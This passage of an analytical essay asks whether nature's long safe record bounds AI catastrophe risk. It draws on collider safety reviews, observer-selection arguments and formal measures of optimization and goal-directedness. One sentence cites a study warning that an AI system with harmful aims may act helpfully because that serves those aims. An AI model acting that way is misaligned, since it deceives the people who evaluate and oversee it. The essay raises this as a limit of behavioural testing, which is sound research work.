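The trials must be independent, so that the result of one doesn't determine the results of others. Steps in a single long process often aren't independent. Suppose nature's operations come in batches of 10^30 that are safe or unsafe together, and the AI training run counts as one batch. Nature's record then contains only 10^10 trials, and the bound rises from 3 × 10^-13 to 3 × 10^-10. In the worst case, all the trials are safe because of one condition they share. On Nielsen's imaginary planet of magnesium sand, billions of years without a fire show only that the sand has not yet had both oxygen and a spark.

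The formula also assumes that every operation in a class carries the same risk. If the risks differ, a safe record limits only their sum, which can be at most about 3. One of the 10^40 operations could have had a 95 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe while the others had none, and there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of a safe record. The average risk would be tiny, but it would greatly understate the risk of repeating that one operation.

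Finally, the formula holds only if risk adds up linearly, so that a thousand operations carry a thousand times the risk of one. Risk adds up this way for lottery tickets, but not for uranium. Sixty one-kilogram lumps of pure uranium-235, stored well apart, can sit safely for years. Combined into a bare sphere, they exceed the critical mass of about 50 kilograms, and a chain reaction starts. A safe record with separate lumps, however long, puts no bound on the risk of combining them.

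### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

Physicists have developed a safe-record argument in far more detail for particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York, and later the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. The collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the planet, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in "strange" quarks, that would convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. And if empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a collision might trigger vacuum decay, in which a bubble of the lower state would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

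It is reassuring that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing violent collisions for billions of years, but the reviewers had to decide which collisions to count. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, warn against using total energy. By that measure, they point out, hitting a fastball would be more dangerous than any collider experiment. A fastball carries about 130 joules, some 20 million times the energy of two gold nuclei colliding at RHIC, but that energy is spread over about 10^25 atoms. To trigger anything new, the energy has to be concentrated in a tiny volume.

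Cosmic-ray collisions should be compared with the LHC's by the energy available to make new particles. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left for making new particles is √(2Emc²), where E is the energy of the cosmic ray and mc² is the energy in a proton's mass, about 10^9 electron volts. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so all of their 1.4 × 10^13 electron volts is available. A cosmic ray needs about 10^17 electron volts to match that, roughly 7,000 times as much.

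*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) therefore counts only cosmic rays above 10^17 electron volts. About 5 × 10^-14 of them hit each square centimetre of the Earth per second, or more than 3 × 10^22 in total since the planet formed. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was expected to have about 10^17 collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun, and 10^31 across the stars of the visible Universe.

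If each programme counts as one trial, the rule of three applied to the Earth's record gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the chance that a programme destroys the planet. That is not very reassuring, because with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, it allows an expected loss of nearly 200,000 lives. The Sun's record lowers the bound to 3 × 10^-9, and the record of all the stars lowers it to 3 × 10^-31, provided that they are tests of the same danger.

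For vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues estimate that 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies have happened in the part of the Universe that could have affected us. They divide RHIC's planned 2 × 10^11 collisions by this number and get an upper bound of 2 × 10^-36 on the chance that RHIC would trigger decay. But RHIC would collide gold, and nuclei that heavy are only about 10^-5 as common as iron in cosmic rays. A collision takes two of them, so f is about 10^-10 and the bound rises to 2 × 10^-26. The bound is still very small even though only one in ten billion of the natural collisions counts.

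### Where the products come to rest

Strangelets raised a harder problem. Jaffe and colleagues calculate that cosmic-ray iron has hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven machine, and the Moon has survived. But a strangelet made this way would be moving fast, and the lunar rock might break it up before it slowed enough to do damage. At RHIC the two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest.

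Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz addressed this in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* They made worst-case assumptions about how strangelets form, which made the Moon's record useless as evidence, so they looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in interstellar space. A few of those collisions would leave a slow strangelet, which a newly forming star could sweep up. A dangerous strangelet would convert the star and cause an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare or non-existent.

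Even this argument has a gap. A strangelet that decayed after, say, a millionth of a second would never reach a star, but it might last long enough to do harm on Earth. Jaffe and colleagues accept this, but reply that a gap in the bound does not make a dangerous strangelet any likelier. They rely mainly on theoretical reasons for doubting that such strangelets exist or that RHIC could make them. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, notes that they had changed their position, and that their revised review acknowledges that unlucky properties could invalidate every empirical bound. Dar and colleagues concede that someone can always invent a hypothesis that escapes their argument, but they consider such hypotheses extremely contrived.

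Kent is right that the record can't exclude these cases. But the reviewers are right that a gap in the record matters only in proportion to how plausible it is, and judging that requires theory. Without a theory of strangelets, nobody could say whether the critics had found a serious possibility or had just narrowed the class of comparable natural events until none were left.

For black holes, the safety argument had to rely on something other than the Earth. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost instantly, but consider what would happen if it didn't. One made by a cosmic ray would enter the ground at close to the speed of light. If it had an electric charge, electrical forces would slow it down, and the Earth could stop it if it had up to half the mass of the heaviest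 black hole the LHC could make. The Sun could stop much heavier ones. A neutral black hole, though, would hit something only about once on its way through the Earth, so it would come out the other side. It would pass through the Sun too. The same black hole made at the LHC might move slowly enough for the Earth to trap it.

The 100,000 natural LHC programmes on the Earth and the billion on the Sun therefore provided no relevant trials for stable, neutral black holes. Giddings and Mangano considered white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop such objects. The LHC could make black holes only if extra dimensions of space strengthened gravity at short distances, so the danger depends on how far the extra strength reaches. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer to consume the Earth than the solar system has left. If it reaches more than about 1.5 nanometres,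 cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be over a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at any distance where the LHC could be dangerous, those white dwarfs would already be gone.

Neutron stars are denser still and provide a further check, but their magnetic fields drain energy from incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano avoid this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit close to another star. Cosmic rays hit the companion, and a neutral black hole made there could travel on into the neutron star, unaffected by the magnetic field.

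The reviewers could reject the Earth's record and choose a better one because they knew how particles lose energy in matter and what a trapped black hole would do next. Counting only nature's operations is like adding up the total energy of cosmic rays. To reason as the collider physicists did, a defender of the argument from nature would need to name the property that could make an AI system dangerous, then find natural processes that had at least as much of it and every opportunity to do the same damage. Evolution and brains are better candidates than storms, but most of N comes from processes that resemble neither evolution nor brains.

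### Histories that nobody could have observed

The bound on vacuum decay has another weakness. If a bubble had destroyed this part of the Universe, nobody would be here to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years therefore gives a false sense of security. Even if vacuum decay sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, all observers would live in the rare regions that had escaped.

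This undermines the first step of the rule of three, which relies on the chance of a safe record, (1 − p)^N, falling as p rises. On Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, people who look back over their own planet's history are certain to find that nothing sterilized it, whatever p is, so their safe record can't favour a low value of p over a high one.

Researchers avoid survivorship bias by looking at places whose destruction would have left people alive to notice. None of the other planets in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. White dwarfs are useful for the same reason. This method doesn't work for vacuum decay, because its bubble moves at the speed of light and would reach us at the same moment as any sign of it.

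For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let τ be the average time before a catastrophe hits a given region. The chance that the region is still intact at time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, and we would be unlikely to find ourselves on one that formed as late as the Earth. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They then use the RHIC review's figure that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than colliders to cause such a disaster, which gives an annual risk from colliders of at most 10^-12.

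In a reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) objects that most catastrophes can strike a planet only after it has formed. A planet's chance of lasting its first 4.6 billion years is then the same whether it formed early or late, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about τ. This objection is correct for asteroids and strangelets but weaker for vacuum decay, since a bubble that passed through before the Earth formed would have prevented it from forming. Kent also objects to the factor of 1,000. Under the most cautious assumptions in the RHIC review, the factor is only 10, and nobody had shown that those assumptions were improbable enough to support a figure like 10^-12.

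Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds do not generally cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. They make an exception for colliders because cosmic rays cause the same kind of collisions naturally. The exception would extend to an AI system only if it had a natural equivalent.

Observer selection hides only disasters that leave no observers. A natural process that killed nine people in ten would have left survivors, so its absence from history is evidence. But an event that kills most people can't happen before there are people, and our species is only about 300,000 years old, while life is roughly four billion years old. If nature has worked at a steady rate, less than one in 10,000 of its operations took place while a catastrophe in this sense was possible. That alone raises the bound from 3 × 10^-13 to about 4 × 10^-9.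 Counting earlier mass extinctions as catastrophes would lengthen the record, but the record would then include at least one catastrophe, since an asteroid killed about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A bound like 3 × 10^-13 holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

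P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe given that its argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the overall risk about 1,000 times the reported figure.

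A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also look at Dar and colleagues' strangelet argument, which put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year of running RHIC. The argument has about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk the argument was meant to establish.

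These errors do happen. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the effect of observer selection. The black-hole argument also changed more than once. Jaffe and colleagues had called it "a pipe dream" that any foreseeable accelerator would approach the conditions for strong quantum gravity, but by 2001, theories with extra dimensions had led physicists to propose studying black holes at the LHC. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how a 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating and was followed by a more complicated argument in 2008. The paper adds that none of this means the LHC is necessarily dangerous.

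Several independent arguments are much safer than one. If two each have one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way. Their first argument is that the black holes should evaporate. If they don't, those made in nature should keep their charge and stop inside the Earth or Sun, so the survival of both shows that they are harmless. If they somehow lose their charge, the survival of dense stars shows the same.

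Someone could object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since no argument can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so the world seems just as likely to end if the pencil isn't dropped, and the two risks cancel. The same reply works for AI only if there is no plausible way for a system that searches to cause a catastrophe. People who worry about AI say there is one, and the number of natural operations isn't evidence either way.

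Premise 4 is the most likely flaw in the argument from nature. Suppose a reader is 99.9 per cent sure that it is true, which is generous given how little supports it, and puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 if it is false. The risk is then about one in a million, some three million times the bound from the rule of three. Raising N from 10^40 to 10^120 would barely change that figure. The safe record also can't be used to estimate the chance of catastrophe if premise 4 is false, because it would then be a record of something else.

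### Igniting the air

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion could set off a chain of nuclear reactions in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Lightning had been heating air for billions of years without starting such a chain, but only to about 30,000 degrees, while a nuclear explosion reaches tens of millions. The danger depended on temperature, so the lightning strikes were not relevant trials.

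So the physicists compared energy gained with energy lost. An early calculation by Edward Teller suggested a danger. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin then wrote a fuller report, which circulated at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1946. They concluded that, at every temperature, hot air would lose more energy as radiation than burning nitrogen would release, so a fire of this kind would go out.

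Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary, which says that no self-sustaining chain reaction is "likely" to start and, a few lines later, that other effects make one "impossible". At the worst temperature the report's authors considered, around 100 billion degrees, energy losses were only about 1.6 times energy gains. But they had deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, and no bomb then under consideration could produce such a temperature.

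Eight years later, weapon designers from the same laboratory got a different calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the expected yield as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Ord and colleagues give an expected range of 4 to 8. The fallout irradiated people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

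The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers expected only lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion, but fast neutrons in the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics but left out a reaction that mattered.

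Expert physicists who knew the stakes were high made both calculations. The atmospheric one covered every temperature and made pessimistic assumptions about the reactions, so a moderate error would probably not have changed its conclusion. The Castle Bravo estimate had no such protection against a missing reaction. Lithium's safe record in nature wouldn't have helped the designers find that reaction. More than nine-tenths of natural lithium is lithium-7, which had been in rocks and seawater for billions of years without exploding, because almost none of it had ever been exposed to neutrons like those in a hydrogen bomb.

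## How optimization is defined and measured

The objection to premise 4 depends on distinguishing directed optimization from raw computation. That is easy for a storm and a chess engine, but judging an AI system requires a general test. Researchers have proposed several, and five cases show how they differ: a ball settling in a bowl, a growing crystal, a hurricane, a thermostat, and a chess engine.

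### How small a target the outcome hits

One proposal measures how hard it would be to do as well by luck. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of measuring what share of them any group makes up. If a process reaches outcome x, its score is:

bits of optimization = −log₂(share of outcomes that rank at least as high as x)

An outcome that barely makes the top half scores one bit, and each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. The best outcome in a million scores about 20 bits, and the best in a trillion about 40. A process that picks outcomes at random averages about 1.4 bits and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 10 or more.

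If we divide the inside of the bowl into 1,024 equal patches and rank them by height, the ball scores 10 bits because it stops in the lowest patch. A thermostat that holds a room within one degree, when the temperature could otherwise be anywhere in a 32-degree range, scores 5 bits. A chess engine that makes 40 moves, choosing each from about 35 legal moves, can score at most 205 bits, because a random player facing the same replies would play the identical game about once in 35^40 attempts.

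The crystal scores highest of all the examples. If each of its 10^20 molecules can face one of two ways, and the ranking puts one perfectly ordered arrangement first, a perfect crystal scores 10^20 bits. A high score therefore isn't enough to show that a process searches.

Yudkowsky therefore adds two conditions. Treating the system as an optimizer must shorten the total description of its behaviour, even counting the description of its goal, and there must be no better explanation without optimization. A coin that lands heads 30 times in a row scores 30 bits if heads ranks first, but "it always lands heads" explains this without giving the coin a preference. Physics likewise explains the ball and the crystal without preferences. By contrast, an observer who can't predict any single move of a strong chess engine may still be able to predict that it will win.

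These conditions depend on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepts this and says that a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without mentioning goals. In the comments under his post, he adds that chess might look to such a mind like water running downhill. One commenter replied that a program could already play perfect checkers, so by this reasoning checkers would require no optimization.

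Another commenter pointed out that a result can be unlikely by chance and still be evidence against an optimizer. If every optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though chance would produce a result at least that good only once in 1,024 attempts. The score measures how unlikely the result would be without an optimizer. Judging whether there was one also requires an estimate of what an optimizer would have done.

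Critics also complain that the measure ignores how many attempts a process needed. In the forum discussion *how to measure optimisation power*, a defender replies that the measure accounts for this implicitly, since an AI that spends all its time calculating and achieves nothing scores zero. That is true when the effort achieves nothing, but two systems that reach the same outcome get the same score even if one took a million times as long. Yudkowsky distinguishes this score from intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

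### Recovery from disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, looks at how a system gets to its outcome. He defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, despite disturbances on the way. Let B be the basin, T the target set and φₜ(x) the state at time t of a system that started at x. In symbols, the definition requires that:

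φₜ(x) is in T for every x in B, once t is large enough

size of T ≪ size of B

If a disturbance moves the system to another state in B, the system still ends up in T.

Flint's first example of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, the next few rounds correct it and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Moving one billiard ball while others are moving changes where they all come to rest, so the billiard table is not an optimizing system. A capped bottle of water isn't one either, because a water molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

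The ball in a bowl qualifies as an optimizing system, but only weakly. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, the ball stops behind it, while a robot built to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, and the robot and ball together can overcome more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. They also differ in what he calls retargetability. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells could make it carry the ball to the top, but no microscopic change to the ball would make it roll somewhere else.

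A crystal in a saturated solution qualifies too. If a corner breaks off, the crystal can regrow its flat faces as long as the solution doesn't get too warm. A thermostat and its room recover when someone opens a window, and turning a dial changes the target temperature. The chess engine qualifies together with its board and opponent, since the opponent's moves are disturbances that the engine can overcome. Reversing the sign of its position scores would make it play to lose.

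The hurricane is harder to classify. It keeps its spinning structure through considerable turbulence, so for a few days its shape could loosely count as a target. But if a push changes its track, it doesn't return to the old one. Flint is inconsistent about a similar case. He denies that a satellite is an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push, but later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system cycling through its target set.

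### Whether a goal predicts the behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in treating a system as if it had goals when doing so helps them predict it. Two groups have turned this idea into formulas.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if the room is cold, heat it". An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less rationally. Let D be the average probability that the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and G the average for the agent descriptions. Each average gives more weight to descriptions that seemed likelier beforehand, for example because they are shorter. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

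P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tested this by moving a triangle around a grid that contained coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the formula identified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to a balloon, the formula gave odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. A 66-step route to a balloon that could be reached in 36 steps still pointed strongly to an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach. For random movement, the formula gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device.

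They also class a falling stone as a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The ball, the crystal and the hurricane are devices for the same reason. The thermostat is "on the knife edge", because describing it by a rule is about as simple as describing it by a goal. The chess engine would count as an agent, judging by what they say about a neural network that plays Go. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short. The network can play well without looking ahead at all, so the test may be detecting the result of earlier search, in this case the training.

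MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a utility function predicts a system's actions. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In the simplest case, with one decision, they model a system that takes action d in situation s with probability:

P(d | s) = e^(β × U(d,s)) / (sum of e^(β × U(d′,s)) over all available actions d′)

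Here U is the expected utility of the action, and β measures how reliably the system picks better actions. At β = 0 it acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues choose the β that best fits the behaviour and compare the prediction with a random guess:

goal-directedness = average of [ln P(action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)]

If they don't know the utility function, they try a whole set of them and take the highest score.

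In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives predicted probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log-probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss would give −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it.

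A ball released to the left or right of the centre of a bowl rolls back towards the centre. A utility function that rewards being at the bottom predicts this perfectly, so the ball scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The thermostat also scores 0.69 for each decision to heat or not. The chess engine can score up to ln 35, or about 3.6, for each move.

| Case | Bits of optimization (Yudkowsky) | Optimizing system? (Flint) | Agent or device? (Orseau and colleagues) | Goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) |
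|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | 10, but physics explains it | Yes, weakly | Device | 0.69 |
| Growing crystal | 10^20, but physics explains it | Yes | Device | High, if the target is an ordered lattice |
| Hurricane | Low, for a target chosen beforehand | Shape for a few days, track no | Device | Low, for reaching a particular place |
| Thermostat | 5, but a simple rule explains it | Yes, and easy to retarget | Borderline | 0.69 per decision |
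| Chess engine | Up to 205 | Yes, and easy to retarget | Agent | Up to 3.6 per move |

Most of these verdicts come from applying the researchers' definitions; the researchers themselves stated only a few. All four measures count the chess engine as an optimizer. They disagree about the ball and the crystal because only Yudkowsky's extra conditions and the formula of Orseau and colleagues allow a mechanical explanation to be preferred. *Defining optimization*, a research group's wiki page, lists "trivial optimization" among its difficult cases and treats the definition as an open research problem.

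### What the user has to supply

Measuring optimization also requires someone to define the possible outcomes and rank them. Any outcome comes top of some ranking. Suppose a hurricane hits a city that only one in 1,000 possible tracks would reach. It can score about 10 bits if someone draws up the ranking afterwards. Testing the same ranking on the next hurricane will probably give a low score. When an optimizer's preferences are unknown, Yudkowsky similarly recommends inferring them from some of the evidence and testing them on the rest.

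Orseau and colleagues show that the classification can depend heavily on the list of possible goals. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Their method classified it as an agent with near certainty when the agent descriptions allowed goals to change. Without that allowance, a device explained the same path better.

According to MacDermott and colleagues, the main decision for a user of their measure of goal-directedness is which variables the utility function may depend on. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score for being directed toward its own actions, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces. If the user leaves out the variable that the system is steering, the system's score may be misleadingly low.

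The measures also need a baseline. The ball's 10 bits assume that it was equally likely to come to rest anywhere in the bowl. Yudkowsky's baseline is what would happen without optimization. On that baseline, the ball would almost certainly roll to the lowest patch anyway, so it scores almost nothing. This result is sensible, but we get it only by deciding beforehand that gravity isn't optimization. The engine's score also depends on the baseline, since a win may be worth dozens of bits compared with random moves but only one bit compared with a player who would have won half the time.

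None of the measures requires the target to be an outcome in the wider world. Bitcoin mining, for example, hits tiny targets that are only numbers. The risk of catastrophe depends more on what the target contains than on its size.

MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that helps in testing for targets in the distant future. If a system's actions can affect a later target only through some earlier state of the world, the system must score at least as high for that earlier state as for the target. A system directed toward an outcome next week is therefore also directed toward the state of the world tomorrow, so testers can look for evidence in that earlier state.

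### Newer tests for AI systems

A chess engine may lose because it lacks ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these causes in language models. They test each ability a task requires separately, then estimate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. The further the model falls below this estimate, the less goal-directed it is by their measure. Most of the models they tested fell below it to some degree.

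*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system's purpose from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, to 4, for self-directed agency across different contexts. Like Flint's test, it checks whether the system keeps to its goal when disturbed, in this case by ambiguous instructions or by someone trying to talk it into a different goal.

However, behaviour alone may mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with harmful aims may act helpfully because that serves those aims, so it also examines the model's internals. But goals may be hard to find there. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's stored numbers which task it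 had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method they were criticizing examines a network's activity while it is running, and they examined only its stored numbers.

### Operation counts and scores

The number of operations doesn't determine any of these scores. Suppose a program has 1,024 bridge designs and a strength rating for each. It runs a knockout tournament, comparing the ratings in each pair of designs and advancing the stronger one. After 1,023 comparisons, only the strongest design remains, which scores 10 bits. Another program also makes 1,023 comparisons but always advances the design that comes first in the list. If the list is in random order, this program's final design scores only 1.4 bits on average.

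Searches can also reach the same score with very different numbers of comparisons. Suppose the designs differ only in the thickness of one beam, and that strength rises to a single peak as the beam gets thicker and then falls. A program can compare the two middle designs, discard the half that can't contain the peak, and repeat with the remaining half. It finds the strongest design after 10 comparisons, scoring the same 10 bits as the tournament with about a hundredth of the comparisons.

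The other measures also don't depend on the number of operations alone. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69 and a mouse that turns at random scores zero, though both make one turn. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues use only what a system observes, does and affects, so a million idle calculations before each action would not change the score. In Flint's example, smaller adjustments take more rounds to reach the same square root, and a program that did the same arithmetic but never updated its guess would not reach it.

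Operation counts limit particular methods. Özkural (2015) calculates in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* that a blind search through possible programs, using all 10^120 of the universe's operations, would be guaranteed to find the right program only if that program were no longer than about 400 bits.

### Can a distinction this relative support the objection?

Critics argue that if so much depends on the description, there is no objective fact about how goal-directed a system is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) identifies four choices an observer has to make: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the cause of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without a rule for which goals are meaningful, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal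 of 20 degrees, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that behaviour can't show which goal a system has. A mouse that runs to some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or anything yellow. They also imagine a mouse so close to a black hole that it will fall in whichever way it turns. Moving at random then works as well as any other movement, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how we model its choices. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures only how well a model fits a system.

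A defender of premise 4 could argue that if a storm is an optimizer under one description and a chess engine is a device under another, their operations may differ only in how people describe them.

But a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still matter. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from on board or from the track, and someone standing on the track needs the speed relative to the track. Similarly, asking about catastrophe settles most of the frame. We have to rank outcomes by whether people survive, and the variables have to describe the world outside the system. In that frame the crystal's 10^20 bits don't count, because the direction its molecules face doesn't affect anyone's survival. The chess engine's bits don't count either, which is right for a system that only plays chess.

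Disturbance tests also depend less on description than the critics suggest. If someone puts a barrier in the bowl, a ball rolling by itself stops, while a robot moving the ball lifts it over, however we describe the two systems. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well they predict. Knowing a system's goal is most useful for predicting what it will do when its usual route is blocked.

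How we predict a system's behavior shouldn't determine whether we consider it dangerous, though. An engineer who has read every line of a guided missile's code can predict its flight without mentioning a goal, so to her the missile is a device, but it will still turn when its target turns. The test devised by Orseau and colleagues can therefore classify a system as a device for a well-informed observer, but that classification doesn't make the system any safer.

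Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. But they would rather put AI systems into realistic simulations and watch how the systems' behaviour changes under different constraints, which is close to what Flint's definition requires.

The critics do show that no single number separates dangerous optimizers from harmless processes. Anyone who makes the objection about a particular AI system has to say what its target set is and which obstacles it can overcome. But operation counts depend at least as much on how a system is described, as the conflicting estimates for life on Earth show. A defender who dismisses optimization because it depends on description would also have to give up premises 1 and 3.

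## Why directed search finds what chance does not

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963), a scientist makes Ice-9, a fictional form of ice that stays solid well above room temperature. Liquid water that touches it freezes into more Ice-9, so a single crystal can freeze the oceans. *Crystalline Ice* quotes a passage in which another character supposes that water on Earth has always frozen in the ordinary way because it has never had a seed of any other kind.

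In Ask Mathematician's *could kurt vonegets ice 9 catastrophy happen* (2012), a physicist concludes that an Ice-9 catastrophe could not really happen. There is a real ice-nine, but it does nothing remarkable. The main argument is that if Ice-9 could form at all, it would have formed somewhere in the oceans during the last several billion years. A crystal usually needs a tiny first crystal, or seed, to grow from, but sooner or later one forms by accident, or a flaw in some surface does the same job. The physicist compares this with Jupiter's moon Europa, where ordinary ice long ago covered the whole surface.

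This is the argument from nature applied to one substance. Nielsen agrees that Ice-9 is unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand years. Four billion years without Ice-9 forming contain four million such periods, so by the rule of three the chance for each is at most about 1 in 1.3 million. But he thinks the oceans' history gives very little information about whether someone could design a seed. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of molecules, and Nielsen argues that only an "infinitesimal fraction" of them have occurred by chance. Someone who understood water deeply would go straight to the promising ones.

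### How far chance could have got

A rough calculation shows how large a seed chance can produce. The oceans contain about 5 × 10^46 water molecules, and neighbouring molecules in liquid water rearrange themselves about once every trillionth of a second. Over four billion years, that makes about 6 × 10^75 rearrangements. Suppose each one is a try at forming a seed, and each molecule in the seed has to take the right one of 32 equally likely positions. A seed of 50 molecules would have formed about three times. A seed of 60 molecules would have had a chance of about 3 × 10^-15 of forming even once in that time.

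Adding ten molecules to the seed therefore makes a nearly certain event nearly impossible. More operations help little, because even if all 10^120 operations in Lloyd's estimate for the universe had been tries, they would have reached seeds of only about 80 molecules.

However, assuming that all positions are equally likely underestimates what chance can produce. Water molecules pull one another into ordered positions, which is why ordinary ice forms so easily. The reassuring argument is therefore stronger for crystals than for a complicated molecular machine, whose parts don't fall into place by themselves. Even with crystals, waiting can fail to reveal a more stable form. The HIV drug ritonavir had been on sale for about two years when, in 1998, a more stable crystal form appeared in the factories and made the original form very hard to produce. Two years in a few factories is a tiny trial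 compared with the history of the oceans, but nobody had known that the more stable form was possible.

### Guessing a 100-bit string

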